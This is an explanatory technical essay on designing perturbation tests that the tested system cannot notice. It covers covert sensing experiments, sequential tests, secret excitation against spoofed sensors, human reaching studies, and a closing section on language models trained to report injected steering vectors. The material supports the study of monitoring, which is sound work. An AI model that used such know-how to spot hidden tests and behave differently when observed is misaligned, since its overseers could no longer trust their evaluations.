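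### A laboratory test of the law

Hao, Shi and colleagues (2022) tested the law with light in *Demonstration of Entanglement-Enhanced Covert Sensing*. Instead of a distant object, they used a modulator, which shifts the phase of a beam by a chosen amount. They then mixed the beam with much stronger random light, which served as the natural noise. The adversary received part of the mixture and had to judge whether the beam was on from the mixture's brightness, the optical counterpart of a sum of squared disturbances.

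Each signal was random, and the researchers kept a reference to compare with the returning light, just as the tester keeps a list of pushes. In one version, they split a beam of random light into a signal and a reference. In the other, they generated entangled pairs and stored one half of each pair in a coil of optical fibre.

The main measurements used an average of 0.0008 signal photons per mode against 160 noise photons, a ratio of one to 200,000. The researchers could still estimate the phase because their light had a very wide range of frequencies, which provided about 250 million modes in 125 microseconds. Entanglement reduced the mean squared error by 46.5%, close to the theoretical maximum of 50%. A test that made one push a minute would take 475 years to make 250 million pushes.

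Hao and colleagues tested the square-root law by varying the duration of the measurement. They first lowered the signal power as the duration grew, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of modes. The adversary's error probability stayed constant, at about 48% by their formula, where guessing would give 50%. When they instead kept the power fixed, the error probability fell as the measurement went on. At that power, their formula gives 39% after 125 microseconds and would give 18% after ten times as long. In terms of η, the adversary's advantage over guessing is about 0.04 in the first series and rises from 0.22 to 0.63 in the second.

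As expected, lowering the power made the error in the phase estimate fall more slowly with time than it did at fixed power. Hao and colleagues measured this only for the version without entanglement, because their source of entangled light wasn't bright enough to test the entangled version.

A separate experiment increased the noise instead of the duration. When the signal power was raised in the same proportion, neither the phase error nor the risk of detection changed. The aircraft formula implies the same for windier air. Stronger gusts allow larger pushes to stay hidden but add proportionally more noise to the responses, so when r = σ the length of the test doesn't depend on σ.

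The brightness of the researchers' noise source wavered slowly, which made the signal much harder for an adversary with a single detector to notice. Testing the law against that adversary would have made hiding look easier than it was, so they tested it against one with a pair of balanced detectors that cancelled the wavering. A tester should likewise be wary of relying on a disturbance that a better instrument would remove.

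The experiment confirms the math for hiding a known random signal in noise. It doesn't cover every way a perturbation test can fail, because the researchers made the noise themselves and the adversary only watched. The phase shift didn't depend on whether the adversary had noticed the beam, but a pilot who suspects a test can stop steering.

### Limits that more data don't lower

According to the combined formula, a long enough test can detect any gain above zero, but in practice other errors stay the same or grow as the test gets longer.

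One limit is drift in the thing being measured. In the experiment by Hao and colleagues, the phase of the apparatus drifted, so they alternated between measuring it and re-stabilising it. An aircraft's passive return can also change, for example as it burns fuel or changes speed, and the tester can't remove the pilot mid-flight to measure it again. If the baseline gain g₀ is uncertain by 0.2, that uncertainty matches the random error of a hidden test after about 7,800 minutes, and flying longer adds little precision. An uncertainty of 0.05 matches the random error only after about two million minutes. For most hidden tests, a rough baseline is therefore good enough, and the tester gains more from reducing the response noise than from measuring the baseline more precisely.

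If the wind drops during the test, the pilot may detect the pushes. Suppose the tester plans the test of 7,645 minutes for gusts of 2 degrees, and the gusts drop to 0.5 degrees for an hour. If the pushes stay at 0.11 degrees, the ratio of their power to that of the gusts rises sixteenfold, and the pilot's evidence per minute rises about 250-fold. That hour gives the pilot about twice as much evidence as the whole test would have given in the expected wind. A calm spell is quite likely over 127 hours, so the tester has to measure the wind throughout and reduce or stop the pushes when it drops.

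Measurement crosstalk is a leak from the tester's equipment into the recorded responses. For example, the current that drives the tab's motor might slightly disturb the rudder sensor. Because the leak follows the pushes, averaging makes it stand out from the noise along with any real correction. A leak proportional to the push produces a constant false gain or hides a real one. A leak of fixed size is worse for a hidden test, because its effect on the measured gain grows as the pushes shrink. Suppose each push always shifts the rudder reading by the equivalent of 0.01 degrees in the opposite direction. With pushes of 0.6 degrees, the false gain is under 0.02. A hidden test of 100,000 minutes uses pushes of only 0.06 degrees, so the false gain rises to 0.17, well over half of the smallest gain the test could otherwise detect.

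The tester can look for crosstalk by clamping the rudder in an empty cockpit and applying the pushes. Any response in the rudder reading must then come from the equipment. The tester can also check the timing of a response, because crosstalk appears at once and a pilot takes time to react.

Equipment also limits how small a push can be. Converters between digital and analogue signals have finite resolution, so a transmitter can't reduce its power indefinitely. Tan and colleagues, who raise this problem, recommend sparse signalling, in which the transmitter sends signals of a fixed size in randomly chosen slots and stays silent in the rest. The number of signals then grows with √n. If the tail tab can't turn the nose by less than 0.2 degrees, a tester could push in about 8,900 of 100,000 minutes, but only about 28,300 of a million. As the previous section showed, rare pushes of this size are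 hardly easier to detect than constant ones with the same total variance. Tan and colleagues also find that the best-hidden sparse signal varies as little as possible in strength, using at most two neighbouring numbers of photons, although such signals are generally not the best for sensing.

In practice, the tightest limit is usually the lifetime of the tested system. In a light aircraft with fuel for five hours, the tester has 300 minutes, too few to detect even full correction with 80% power at η = 0.1. Later flights with the same pilot extend the test, but if the pilot keeps records, the pushes have to be smaller from the start. If the tested system is an autopilot whose manufacturer replaces the software every 30 days, the tester has at most 43,200 minutes with each version, which is enough to detect a gain of 0.32.

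The tester also can't save time by pushing more often if the pilot needs about a minute to respond. Tahmasbi and Bloch cite earlier work on covertly measuring how a system responds over time, which found that the bandwidth of the probing signals (the range of frequencies they cover) must grow in proportion to their duration. Hao and colleagues had more bandwidth than they needed, but the tester has very little when the pilot responds slowly.

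A tester can make up for a short lifetime by pooling data from several similar systems, provided they don't share information. Suppose five pilots with the same training each fly for five hours, and each corrects with a gain of 0.5. With η = 0.1 for each pilot separately, the tester can use pushes of about 0.26 degrees, and the pooled data have a power of about 80% after 25 hours of flying in total, compared with 127 hours for a single pilot. The result applies only to the group, since the data from any one flight are too weak to show whether that pilot was steering. The shorter test also depends on the pilots never comparing their records. If they did, their joint advantage over guessing could be as high as 0.22.

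## Deciding while the data arrive

The tests described so far fix the number of pushes in advance, although the data arrive one minute at a time. A strong correction may be obvious long before the planned end. A tester who stops at that point saves flying time and gives the pilot fewer pushes to notice. But the tester can't simply run an ordinary test after every push and stop at the first significant result.

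### Why repeated looks cause false alarms

Testing the data repeatedly as they arrive raises the risk of a false alarm. Suppose the tester plans 275 pushes of 0.3σ but calculates the gain after every tenth of the data, about once every 27 minutes, and reports a pilot the first time the result is significant. If the cockpit is empty, this procedure gives a false alarm about 19% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, and about 17% with the one-sided test used here. Ten independent tests would give 40%, but the rate is lower here because the ten looks share most of their data. The rate rises with the number of looks and approaches 100% if the tester keeps collecting and testing data indefinitely.

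A stricter cut-off solves the problem if the tester plans the looks beforehand. With ten equally spaced looks, the cut-off has to rise from 1.645 to about 2.27 standard errors at every look to keep the total false-alarm rate at 5%. The next two tests allow a look after every push.

### Wald's test

Abraham Wald published the sequential probability ratio test in 1945. It keeps a running score of how strongly the data favour a pilot with a stated gain over an empty cockpit, and it ends when the score is clear enough in either direction. The steps are:

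1. Choose the gain g to test for, the false-alarm rate α and the probability of a miss β. Here they are 0.5, 5% and 20%.
2. Set an upper limit of ln((1 − β)/α) and a lower limit of ln(β/(1 − α)). Here they are ln 16 = 2.77 and −1.56.
3. Start the score at zero. After each push pᵢ and response yᵢ, add −g·pᵢ·yᵢ/r² − g²·pᵢ²/(2r²).
4. Report a pilot if the score reaches the upper limit, report no pilot if it reaches the lower limit, and otherwise push again.

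Step 3 adds the logarithm of the ratio between the response's probability with a pilot and its probability without one. If the nose turns 0.5 degrees to the right after a push of 0.6 degrees to the left, the score rises by 0.026. If it turns 0.5 degrees further left instead, the score falls by 0.049. The upper limit is ln 16 because a score that high should occur in 80% of tests with a pilot but only 5% of tests without one, a ratio of 16.

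With pushes of 0.3σ and r = σ, the score rises by an average of g²a²/(2r²) = 0.01125 per push if the pilot exists and falls by the same amount if the cockpit is empty. With a pilot, the score ends at 2.77 in 80% of tests and at −1.56 in the rest, an average of 1.91. Dividing that by the average rise per push gives about 170 pushes. The same calculation for an empty cockpit gives 119. The fixed test needs 275 either way. The true averages are about 7% higher, because the last step usually carries the score slightly past the limit.

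No other test with the same two error rates needs fewer pushes on average in either case, but a single run can take many more than the average. About 16% of tests with a pilot and 9% of tests without one are still undecided after 275 pushes, so a tester with fuel for five hours needs a rule for what to conclude if the fuel runs out before the test reaches a decision.

The pilot's real gain may also differ from the gain assumed in the formula. If the real gain is 0.25 instead of 0.5, the score has no tendency to rise or fall. The test then takes about 192 pushes on average and detects the pilot 36% of the time, about as often as the fixed test.

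The score in Wald's test also assumes Gaussian response noise with a known standard deviation and no drift. If r is 2.5 degrees but the tester uses 2, each response counts for more than it should, and both kinds of error become more common.

### A running wager

A tester who doesn't trust the noise model can rely on random push directions alone, giving every push the same size and choosing its direction by a fair coin flip. If nothing corrects the pushes, a push's direction has no connection with the response after it, whatever the wind is doing, so nobody can win money in the long run by betting at even odds that the nose will turn against the push.

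The tester places that bet with imaginary money, starting with a total of 1. Each minute, the tester stakes a fraction of the current total on the response opposing the push. With a gain of 0.5 and pushes of 0.3σ, the response opposes the push 56% of the time, and the best fraction to stake is 12%. A win then multiplies the total by 1.12 and a loss by 0.88. The tester reports a pilot if the total ever reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%.

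Ville's inequality guarantees that at most 5% of such tests give a false alarm when the cockpit is empty, even if the tester looks after every push and stops whenever they like. This holds because the bets are fair, which keeps the average total at 1 under any stopping rule. If more than one test in 20 reached a total of 20, those tests alone would bring the average above 1. Statisticians call a running total with this property an e-process. Wald's score is the logarithm of an e-process, as long as his model of the noise is correct.

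Betting only on the direction of the response wastes the information in its size. The tester can do better by looking at the response first and then betting on which way the coin fell, with a larger bet after a larger response. Let s be +1 for a push to the right and −1 for a push to the left, and count responses to the right as positive. The tester multiplies the total by

1 − s·tanh(g·a·y/r²)

where tanh is a function that keeps the bet between −1 and 1. The bet is still fair in an empty cockpit, because a strong gust makes the response large without revealing the coin. On average, the total reaches 20 after about 270 pushes, compared with about 420 when the tester bets on direction alone.

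The table compares the three tests for a gain of 0.5 and pushes of 0.3σ. Each has a false-alarm rate of at most about 5% and a power of about 80%.

| Test | Longest run | Average with a pilot | Average in an empty cockpit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of pushes | 275 | 275 | 275 |
| Wald's test | No limit | 170 | 119 |
| Wager with sized bets, ended at 400 | 400 | 230 | 390 |

If the tester stops the betting test after 275 perturbations, its power is only about 65%. The test is also slow when there is no corrective response, because it has no lower threshold for stopping. Low winnings may mean that there is no response or that the tester bet badly.

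Bad bets can keep the test from detecting a response, even though they don't raise the risk of false alarms. A tester who bets on a gain of 0.5 when the pilot's gain is 0.25 makes no progress on average, just as in Wald's test. Testers usually avoid this by splitting the starting stake between several gains, such as 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and adding up the five totals. The combined bet is still fair. In the worst case, the tester wastes four fifths of the stake, which delays the result by about 145 pushes at a gain of 0.5.

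The wager is valid whatever the shape, strength or drift of the wind, provided that the coin is fair, the tester fixes the betting rule before seeing the data, and the push affects the response only through a correction. The tester would also win if a tail fin, rather than a pilot, straightened the aircraft. If the passive gain g₀ is known, the tester can remove the fin's contribution by adding g₀·p to each response before betting.

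The wager also suits a tester who has to work in short sessions. The tester can stake the total from one flight on the next, and the chance of a false alarm over the whole series stays at or below 5%. Running a separate 5% test on each of ten flights could raise that chance to as much as 40%.

### Stopping early while hidden

Early stopping saves more time in a hidden test than in an open one. When there is a pilot, Wald's test reduces the average total variance the tester has to add from 24.7σ² to 15.3σ². The length of a hidden test is proportional to the square of that total, so the average length falls from 7,645 minutes to about 2,900, or 48 hours, with pushes of 0.14 degrees. In an empty cockpit, the same test lasts about 2,050 minutes.

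These figures limit the pilot's relative entropy on average over many tests. A test that runs three times as long as average gives its pilot three times as much evidence. A tester who can't accept that has to set a maximum length and choose the size of the pushes for that length, which loses much of the saving.

Chang and Bloch study early stopping under a time limit of this kind. Their prober wants to find out which of a finite list of states a system is in. At each step, the prober either does nothing or makes one of several probes. The prober's strategy has three parts:

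- Probe at random, with a probability proportional to 1/√n, where n is the time allowed.
- Choose the kind of probe according to whichever state currently looks most likely.
- Stop when the evidence for one state passes a set threshold against every rival.

As mentioned earlier, the error probability falls exponentially with √n. The rate depends on how much the tester learns from a push divided by how easily the pilot notices it. If the tester learns equally much from two kinds of push, the tester should use the less noticeable one more often, although in an open test the difference in noticeability wouldn't matter.

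For the aircraft, their formula gives an error probability of roughly

exp(−g²·η·√(2n))

This leaves out constant factors, so it is only a guide. With g = 0.5 and η = 0.1, it gives 4.5% at 7,645 minutes. Making the test four times as long squares this figure, to 0.2%. If the tester didn't have to shrink the pushes to keep them hidden, using four times as many pushes would raise the figure to the fourth power, or about 0.0004%.

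The proof assumes that the prober knows exactly what each probe would produce in each state, that each reading depends only on the current probe, and that doing nothing reveals nothing about the state. It also assumes that no combination of probes looks exactly like doing nothing, since otherwise the prober could probe constantly without being noticed. Chang and Bloch's proof that their rate is the best possible covers only strategies that choose the next probe from the current best guess, so a strategy that used the past in some other way could in theory do better.

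The most doubtful assumption for the aircraft is that the state stays the same during the test, because a suspicious pilot can change it by letting go of the controls.

### Noticing when steering begins

The state may also change for reasons unrelated to the test. For example, the cockpit may be empty for the first hour before a passenger takes the controls. The tester then needs to work out when the steering began. Lo and Bloch analyse this problem for a hidden prober who wants to announce a change soon after it happens but must rarely announce one too early.

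They assume that the change is equally likely at every step until it happens, and that both sides know this probability. Suppose there is a 5% chance each minute that somebody takes the controls. After 273 minutes, the chance that nobody has done so is less than one in a million. A tester who accepts a one-in-a-million chance of a false alarm could therefore wait 273 minutes and announce that there is a pilot without making any pushes.

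Hidden probing improves on this only slightly when the false-alarm limit is strict. If α is the allowed false-alarm probability, the average delay is approximately

|ln α|/d − C·√|ln α|

In the example, d is |ln(1 − 0.05)| = 0.051. The first term is the time spent waiting, which hidden probing doesn't change. The second term is the time probing saves, where C depends on the concealment limit and on how informative and noticeable the probes are. Squaring the false-alarm probability, for example from one in a thousand to one in a million, doubles the first term but increases the time saved by only 41%.

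In Lo and Bloch's simulations, hidden probing shortened the average delay by about 63% when they allowed a false-alarm probability of 37%, and by about 16% when they allowed less than one in a million. Their limit on relative entropy kept the adversary's advantage over guessing below about 0.14.

The saving would be smaller for the aircraft. In the simulation, the change raised the probability of a positive reading after a probe from 20% to 80%, so a few probes were enough to reveal it. Small pushes against a pilot with a gain of 0.5 give less than a fifth as much information as those probes for the same risk of detection, and C shrinks in proportion.

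Lo and Bloch also find that probing with the same small probability at every step keeps the delay within a bounded number of steps of the shortest possible, however strict the false-alarm limit. A tester therefore has little to gain from probing more often when the data begin to look suspicious.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a change is certain to come. A tester who thinks the cockpit may stay empty for the whole flight can't learn anything by waiting, so all the evidence has to come from the pushes. In that case, the small saving in Lo and Bloch's formula understates the value of hidden probing.

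### Secret excitation in control systems

Control engineers already look for a known random signal in streams of data to catch false sensor readings. Satchidanandan and Kumar show what engineers can prove with such a signal. In the aircraft, the equivalent would be an uncompromised autopilot that relies on a compass an intruder has tampered with. The intruder knows how the autopilot works and can replace the true headings with any others.

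Without secret excitation, the autopilot can't detect an intruder who falsifies the compass readings. The intruder knows which headings the compass has reported and can therefore calculate every rudder command. With those commands, the intruder can simulate a second aircraft, with its own random gusts, and report its headings instead. The simulated headings are statistically indistinguishable from real ones, even if the real aircraft is flying in circles.

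Now let the autopilot add a secret random push p, with variance a², to each command. It then makes two checks on the reported changes of heading:

1. Subtract the turn that the whole command should have caused, including the secret push. The remainder should have the variance of the gusts, σ².
2. Subtract the same turn without the secret push. The remainder should have a variance of σ² + a².

Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that an intruder who passes both checks forever can add only a distortion whose average power (its average square) is zero. To see why, let w be the real gust and v the intruder's distortion. Passing the first check means that v² + 2vw averages to zero. Comparing the two checks shows that p·v also averages to zero.

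The intruder sees only the sum of the push and the gust, so the best estimate of the gust is a fixed fraction of that sum, σ²/(σ² + a²). Any distortion correlated with the gust must therefore also be correlated with the push. Correlation with the push is impossible, so v·w averages zero, and so does v².

In the long run, this works for secret pushes of any size. The proof is harder when the noise isn't Gaussian, because the best estimate of the gust may not be a fixed fraction of the sum. Satchidanandan and Kumar get around this by giving the excitation the same distribution as the noise, so that the best estimate is always half the sum. But this doubles the variance of the disturbances and raises their standard deviation by 41%. A hidden test could use excitation that strong only if the excitation replaced existing noise.

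A distortion with zero average power can still do harm. An intruder who falsifies the compass for ten minutes and then stops leaves no trace in an average over infinitely many minutes, but ten minutes may be enough to fly into a mountain. Satchidanandan and Kumar therefore also discuss tests on limited amounts of data, and give three reasons why Wald's test doesn't suit their problem:

- Nobody knows what the false readings will look like, so there is no second distribution to compare with the honest one.
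- The intruder could be a "sleeper agent" who behaves honestly for months, so the test can never safely end with a verdict of "no attack".
- Averaging over all past data hides short bursts of false readings.

They propose calculating the test statistic over a moving window of recent data instead. In their simulation, the windowed statistic started to climb at about the time the false readings began, at step 4,500. But the secret excitation was as strong as the natural noise, so the result doesn't show how quickly noise-sized excitation would reveal an attack.

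A pilot may steer only now and then, so a tester also faces the last two problems. The first problem is less serious for a tester because they can state in advance the gain a pilot should show.

### The cumulative-sum test

Salimi, Dey and Ahlén (2018), in *Sequential Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Watermarking*, replace the moving window with a cumulative sum. The running score is Wald's, except that the test resets it to zero whenever it falls below zero. Months of attack-free data therefore can't build up a large negative score that would delay detection of a later attack. The test can only raise an alarm or continue.

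A tester can use the same method to notice when a pilot takes over. At a = 0.3σ, the score rises by an average of 0.01125 per push once a pilot with a gain of 0.5 is steering. In *Sequential detection of Replay attacks*, Naha, Teixeira and colleagues (2020) set the alarm threshold at the logarithm of the desired average time between false alarms. They prefer specifying this time to specifying a false-alarm probability because a control system may run for a very long time before an attack. With an average of one false alarm every 10,000 pushes, or about one a week, the threshold would be 9.2, and the tester would notice the pilot after an average of about 730 pushes.

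That threshold is stricter than necessary, because by direct calculation it allows only about one false alarm in a million pushes. Lowering it to about 4.6 gives the intended rate of one in 10,000 and cuts the average delay to about 335 pushes, or five and a half hours. A tester should therefore simulate the test on an empty cockpit before choosing the threshold.

Salimi and colleagues' main improvement is to use the record of the secret excitation in the score. Earlier tests used only the residual, the difference between the reported measurement and the controller's prediction. When the measurements are false, the residual also correlates with the excitation, because the prediction includes the excitation's effect and the false measurements don't.

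If the intruder simulates a second aircraft and the secret pushes have a power ratio of ε = 0.1, a test that uses the record of the pushes gains ε/2 = 0.05 of relative entropy per step. A test of the residual's variance alone gains about ε²/4, or 0.0023. With a threshold of ln 100, the first test raises an alarm after roughly 90 steps on average, and the second after almost 2,000. Having the record gives the tester the same advantage over the pilot.

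Salimi and colleagues can use such a score only because they assume that the controller knows the statistics of the false measurements, an assumption Satchidanandan and Kumar reject. Naha and colleagues avoid the disagreement by studying a narrower attack, in which the intruder records genuine measurements and plays them back later. The intruder does not need to understand the system to do this, and the controller can work out the statistics of the recording from its own behaviour.

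Naha and colleagues add two results that also apply to a perturbation test. In a system with several inputs, the best excitation puts all its power into a single combination of them. Similarly, spreading pushes over variables that the pilot doesn't control is wasteful. If an input takes several steps to affect the measurement, the test must compare each residual with the excitation from that many steps earlier, or the correlation it relies on disappears.

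### The price in control performance

Secret excitation makes a system work slightly worse, even when nobody is attacking it. Engineers measure this effect with a control cost, a weighted sum of the average squared deviation from the target and the average squared effort of the controller. Salimi and colleagues prove that the increase in this cost is proportional to the variance of the excitation.

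The table applies their formulas to one of their numerical examples. The process noise has a variance of 1, so the first column also gives the power ratio. The delays are approximate upper limits on the average time to an alarm, for a false-alarm setting of 1%.

| Variance of excitation | Increase in control cost | Delay using the residual only | Delay using the excitation record too |
|---|---|---|---|
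| 0 | 0% | 72 steps | 72 steps |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 71 steps | 70 steps |
| 0.1 | 11% | 64 steps | 54 steps |
| 1 | 112% | 28 steps | 16 steps |

Noise-sized excitation hardly helps in this example, because the attack is easy to detect without it. The false measurements have a variance of 4, whereas genuine ones would have a variance of about 2.3. Against an intruder who imitates the real system perfectly, the excitation would provide all the evidence, and even an excitation variance of 0.01 would make detection possible, though slow.

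Engineers have looked for ways to avoid disturbing the machine. Naha and colleagues describe earlier work in which the controller adds the excitation only periodically. In other designs, the sensor adds a secret signal to its measurements before sending them, and the receiver removes it before the controller uses them. This doesn't disturb the machine, but it fails if the intruder can reach the measurements before the sensor adds the signal.

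Neither method would help a tester much. The pilot could discover the schedule if the pushes came at set times, and would have nothing to correct if the signal never disturbed the aircraft. But a hidden test has little need of either method, because its pushes are too small to affect the flight noticeably. In the aircraft model, pushes raise the variance of the heading and the variance of the disturbances by the same fraction. That fraction is about 0.3% in the hidden test of 7,645 minutes, while open pushes of 2 degrees would double both variances. The main drawback of hiding the test is therefore the extra flying time.

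## What experiments on people and language models show

The pilot in the calculations so far corrects every disturbance by the same fraction and can't tell a push from a gust. Real systems differ from this pilot in both ways. The best evidence comes from people, because researchers have measured both how much people correct for pushes and how well they detect them, using pushes of the same sizes.

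### Reaching with a rotated cursor

In *Dissociating the behavioral and computational features of implicit motor learning*, Kim, Darley and colleagues (2026) had 16 young adults slide a stylus across a tablet towards a target 9 cm away. They couldn't see their hand, only a cursor on a screen above it. On some reaches the researchers rotated the cursor's path, so that when the hand moved straight ahead, the cursor might move 1° to the right. The rotation was 0°, or 1, 2, 3, 6 or 10° to either side, with 70 reaches at each of these 11 levels. Each of these reaches came between two unrotated ones.

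After a 1° rotation to the right, participants corrected on the next reach by aiming about half a degree further left than they had just before the rotation. The gain of 0.50 (95% confidence interval 0.40 to 0.60) happens to match the pilot with g = 0.5. Passive return can't explain the correction, because a rotated image exerts no force on the hand.

Corrections offset a smaller fraction of larger rotations. A single straight line fitted to all rotations up to 10° gives a gain of only 0.32. A tester who got this gain from large, open pushes and used it to plan a hidden test would apply about 2.4 times as many small pushes as necessary.

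In a session on another day, the same people made 800 reaches with the same rotations and said after each one whether the researchers had perturbed it. Half of the reaches were unrotated, and each non-zero rotation occurred 40 times. The score, d′, is the z value of the hit rate minus the z value of the false-alarm rate. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. Kim and colleagues set the detection threshold at a d′ of 1, which corresponds to about 69% correct answers from someone who doesn't favour either answer. On average, participants reached the threshold at 3.62°, about 1.75 times the standard deviation of their unperturbed reaches (2.07°).

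The participants knew that half of the reaches were perturbed, had seen examples, and learned after each answer whether it was right. Somebody who doesn't expect a test would probably do worse on any single reach.

### What one participant's data could show

The narrow confidence interval around 0.50 comes from all 16 people's data combined. A tester usually has only one system to test, so what one participant's data could have shown also matters.

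The response is the difference between two reaches. If reaches vary independently, its noise is √2 × 2.07, or 2.93°. For a gain of 0.5, rotations of 1°, a 5% false-alarm rate and 80% power, the sample-size formula gives

n = 6.18 × 2.93² / (0.5² × 1²) ≈ 212

Each participant made only 140 reaches with rotations of 1° to the left or right, which gives a power of about 65%. Roughly one participant in three would therefore show no significant correction even if all had a gain of 0.5. The t statistic in the preprint implies that the 16 individual gains had a standard deviation of about 0.21. The formula predicts 0.25 from noise alone, so these data give no sign that the participants' true gains differed.

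Subtracting the reach before the rotation doubles the variance of the noise. Kim and colleagues did it to remove any effect left over from the previous rotation. A tester who uses random pushes could analyze only the reach after each push, and would then need only about 106 pushes. This works as long as the participant's aim doesn't drift slowly during the session, since the subtraction also removes drift.

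### Weak evidence adds up

The largest rotation that a tester can hide is smaller than 3.62°. That threshold applies to a single reach, and it is a loose standard even for one reach, because a d′ of 1 means beating guessing by 0.38, almost four times the concealment limit of 0.1 used in the earlier examples.

A hidden test also uses many pushes. If d′ is proportional to the size of the rotation, as the preprint's linear fits suggest, a 1° rotation gives a d′ of about 0.28. If a person combines independent impressions perfectly, their d′ grows with the square root of the number of reaches.

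| Rotations of 1° | Combined d′ | Advantage over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 1.0 | 0.38 |
| 50 | 2.0 | 0.67 |
| 212 | 4.0 | 0.96 |

By the time the tester has enough data to detect the correction, this ideal participant would be almost certain of being tested. The figures may be too high, since d′ could rise more slowly than linearly near zero. But even someone who ignored the feel of their hand and looked only for extra scatter in the cursor's errors could beat guessing by about 0.7 after 212 rotations.

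We do not know whether real people combine faint impressions this well. Kim and colleagues asked about each reach separately and mixed the 1° rotations with much larger ones. To measure how well small rotations stay hidden over a series of reaches, they would have had to give some people a session with only small rotations and others a session with no rotations, then ask everyone at the end which kind they had been given.

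To be safe against the ideal participant, a tester can use the combined formula from the section on where hiding makes the test useless. With η = 0.1 and the noisier difference between two reaches, the formula gives about 30,600 rotations of 0.08°. Each rotation is followed by an unrotated reach, so the test needs about 37 times as many reaches as each participant made in the correction session. The calculation also assumes that people still correct half of a 0.08° rotation, although the smallest rotation in the experiment was 12 times larger.

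### People's own errors are a poor disguise

Participants corrected 1° rotations, although these were only half the size of a typical error in an ordinary reach and so seemed well hidden. They largely ignored their own 1° errors. In the reaches with rotations of at most 1°, the gain was 0.50 for the rotation and 0.07 for the participant's own error. When Kim and colleagues grouped all the data by the size of both kinds of error, the rotation explained 95% of the variation in the corrections and the participants' own errors explained 1%.

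A rule based only on the total error could not produce this difference. The participants also had a rough sense of where the hand went, from their muscles, their joints and the brain's own commands. That sense matches the cursor if the hand feels 1° too far left and the cursor also appears 1° too far left, but not if the hand feels on target and the cursor appears 1° to the right.

Kim and colleagues compared three mathematical models of the corrections. In the best model for all 16 participants, the motor system compares the felt position of the hand with the seen position of the cursor, and corrects a fixed fraction of the mismatch whenever it exceeds a threshold. The felt position already reflects a participant's own errors, so those errors are largely predictable noise. The uncertainty in comparing the felt and seen positions is what hides a rotation, so if the motor system is the detector,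 σ should be that uncertainty rather than the natural variability of 2.07°.

The participants also used both sources of information when they answered questions, but combined them differently. For 15 of the 16, the best-fitting model of their answers combines the felt and seen positions with prior expectations in a statistically optimal way. Yet they couldn't reliably report rotations much smaller than 4°. The people with the strongest corrections were not the best at detecting rotations (r² = 0.03), although with only 16 participants, a correlation of up to about 0.6 is still possible. Asking people whether they noticed anything can therefore miss information that already affects their movements.

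One argument for hiding a test is that a system that recognised the pushes could stop correcting them while still correcting other errors. People don't seem able to do this in simple reaching movements. Kim and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which participants adapted to small visual errors even though they knew about them and had been told to ignore them. If a correction is that involuntary, the tester doesn't need to hide the test.

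### Other experiments on people

An earlier study gave a similar detection threshold. In *Did I do that?* (Gaffin-Cahn, Hudson and Landy, 2019), five people, including the first author, made 4,000 reaches each. Half of the reaches ended with false feedback about where the finger had landed, off by 1 to 5 times the person's own standard deviation in either distance or direction. People detected the false feedback once it was off by about 1.5 standard deviations.

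These participants apparently ignored the feel of their hand and reported a perturbation only when the feedback showed a large miss, so they judged the total deviation, as the pilot does in the basic model. Kim and colleagues suggest several reasons for the difference from the earlier study, in which the screen was vertical while the hand moved horizontally, the targets lay in all directions, and people saw their true finger position after every answer. How well the same natural noise hides a push may therefore depend on the task. The study included no perturbation smaller than one standard deviation, so it provides little evidence about pushes of 0.1σ or 0.3σ.

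*Sensorimotor adaptation impedes perturbation detection in grasping* (Müller, Bendixen and Kopiske, 2024) measured correction and detection in the same movements. In the main experiment, 48 people looked at a small metal block in a mirror while grasping a hidden block that could be up to 12 mm longer or shorter. The researchers tracked how far the fingers opened, and after each grasp the participants said whether the block they felt was larger or smaller than the one they saw.

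When the mismatch appeared suddenly and then stayed the same, people judged it well on the first grasp and less well on later ones. Their judgement didn't decline when the mismatch kept changing. The decline probably happened because people adjusted their grip to the constant mismatch and so stopped making the clumsy grasps that had revealed it. As in the cursor experiment, people who corrected more strongly were neither better nor worse at detection overall.

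People therefore notice a constant push less as they correct it, but the ideal pilot adds their own corrections back in and finds a constant push much easier to detect than random ones. A tester who knows that the tested system doesn't keep a record of its corrections has more freedom, but the grasping study doesn't show how much. Its mismatches started at 3 mm on blocks of 40 to 48 mm, and Müller and colleagues chose them to measure what people can notice, not to pass for natural variation.

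In the third study, *Implicit reward-based motor learning* (2023), van Mastrigt, Tsay and colleagues gave people rewards instead of showing them a cursor as they reached. A pleasant sound meant the hand had passed through an invisible zone around the target, and a buzz meant it had missed. For 20 people, the researchers moved this zone by 1.5° every 100 reaches until it was 7.5° off target. For another 28, they moved it by 25° in total. They expected the smaller shift to go unnoticed because it was within one or two standard deviations of normal reaching, and cited Gaffin-Cahn and colleagues in support.

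Afterwards, the researchers told participants that the feedback had been shifted and asked them to choose the direction. The small-shift group chose correctly less often than chance, whereas people who hadn't noticed the shift should have been right about half the time. Participants may have misread the pictures of the two options, which the researchers redrew for the large-shift group. The result is therefore weak evidence that the shift was hidden. Answers to a single question at the end also depend on memory and confidence.

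Van Mastrigt and colleagues describe an earlier reward experiment with a 25° shift, after which people were told to aim straight at the target, without feedback. Their reaches still pointed about 5° towards the shifted zone. They could stop the rest of the correction when asked, so it was apparently deliberate. Hiding the test may therefore matter more when measuring a deliberate correction than when measuring the automatic response to a rotated cursor.

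### Detecting injected activations

Researchers can change a language model's internal state directly. A model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates long lists of numbers called activations. In activation steering, researchers add another list, called a steering vector, to an activation. To make a vector for "London", for example, they can take the activation from a prompt about London and subtract the average activation for neutral words. A multiplier called the strength sets how much of the vector they add.

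Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report such injections and tested them on 121 concepts that were not in the training data. The best model reported 95.5% of the injections, and no model raised a false alarm on unmodified activations. For Gemma 2 9B, a fairly small model from Google, they give these rates:

| Injection strength | Injections reported after training |
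|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 2 | 94% |

Before training, Gemma reported no injections, and none of the other six models reported more than about 8%.

Detection rises more sharply with strength than Rivera and Africa's theory predicts. They describe detection as a Gaussian test whose signal-to-noise ratio is proportional to the strength of the push. A curve of this kind that passes through 56% and 94% would give a detection rate of about 29% at strength 0.5 and a false-alarm rate of about 10%, but both measured rates were zero. The trained model seems to report a push only when the evidence is fairly strong. As with people, a low rate of reports doesn't prove that the push left no trace in the model.

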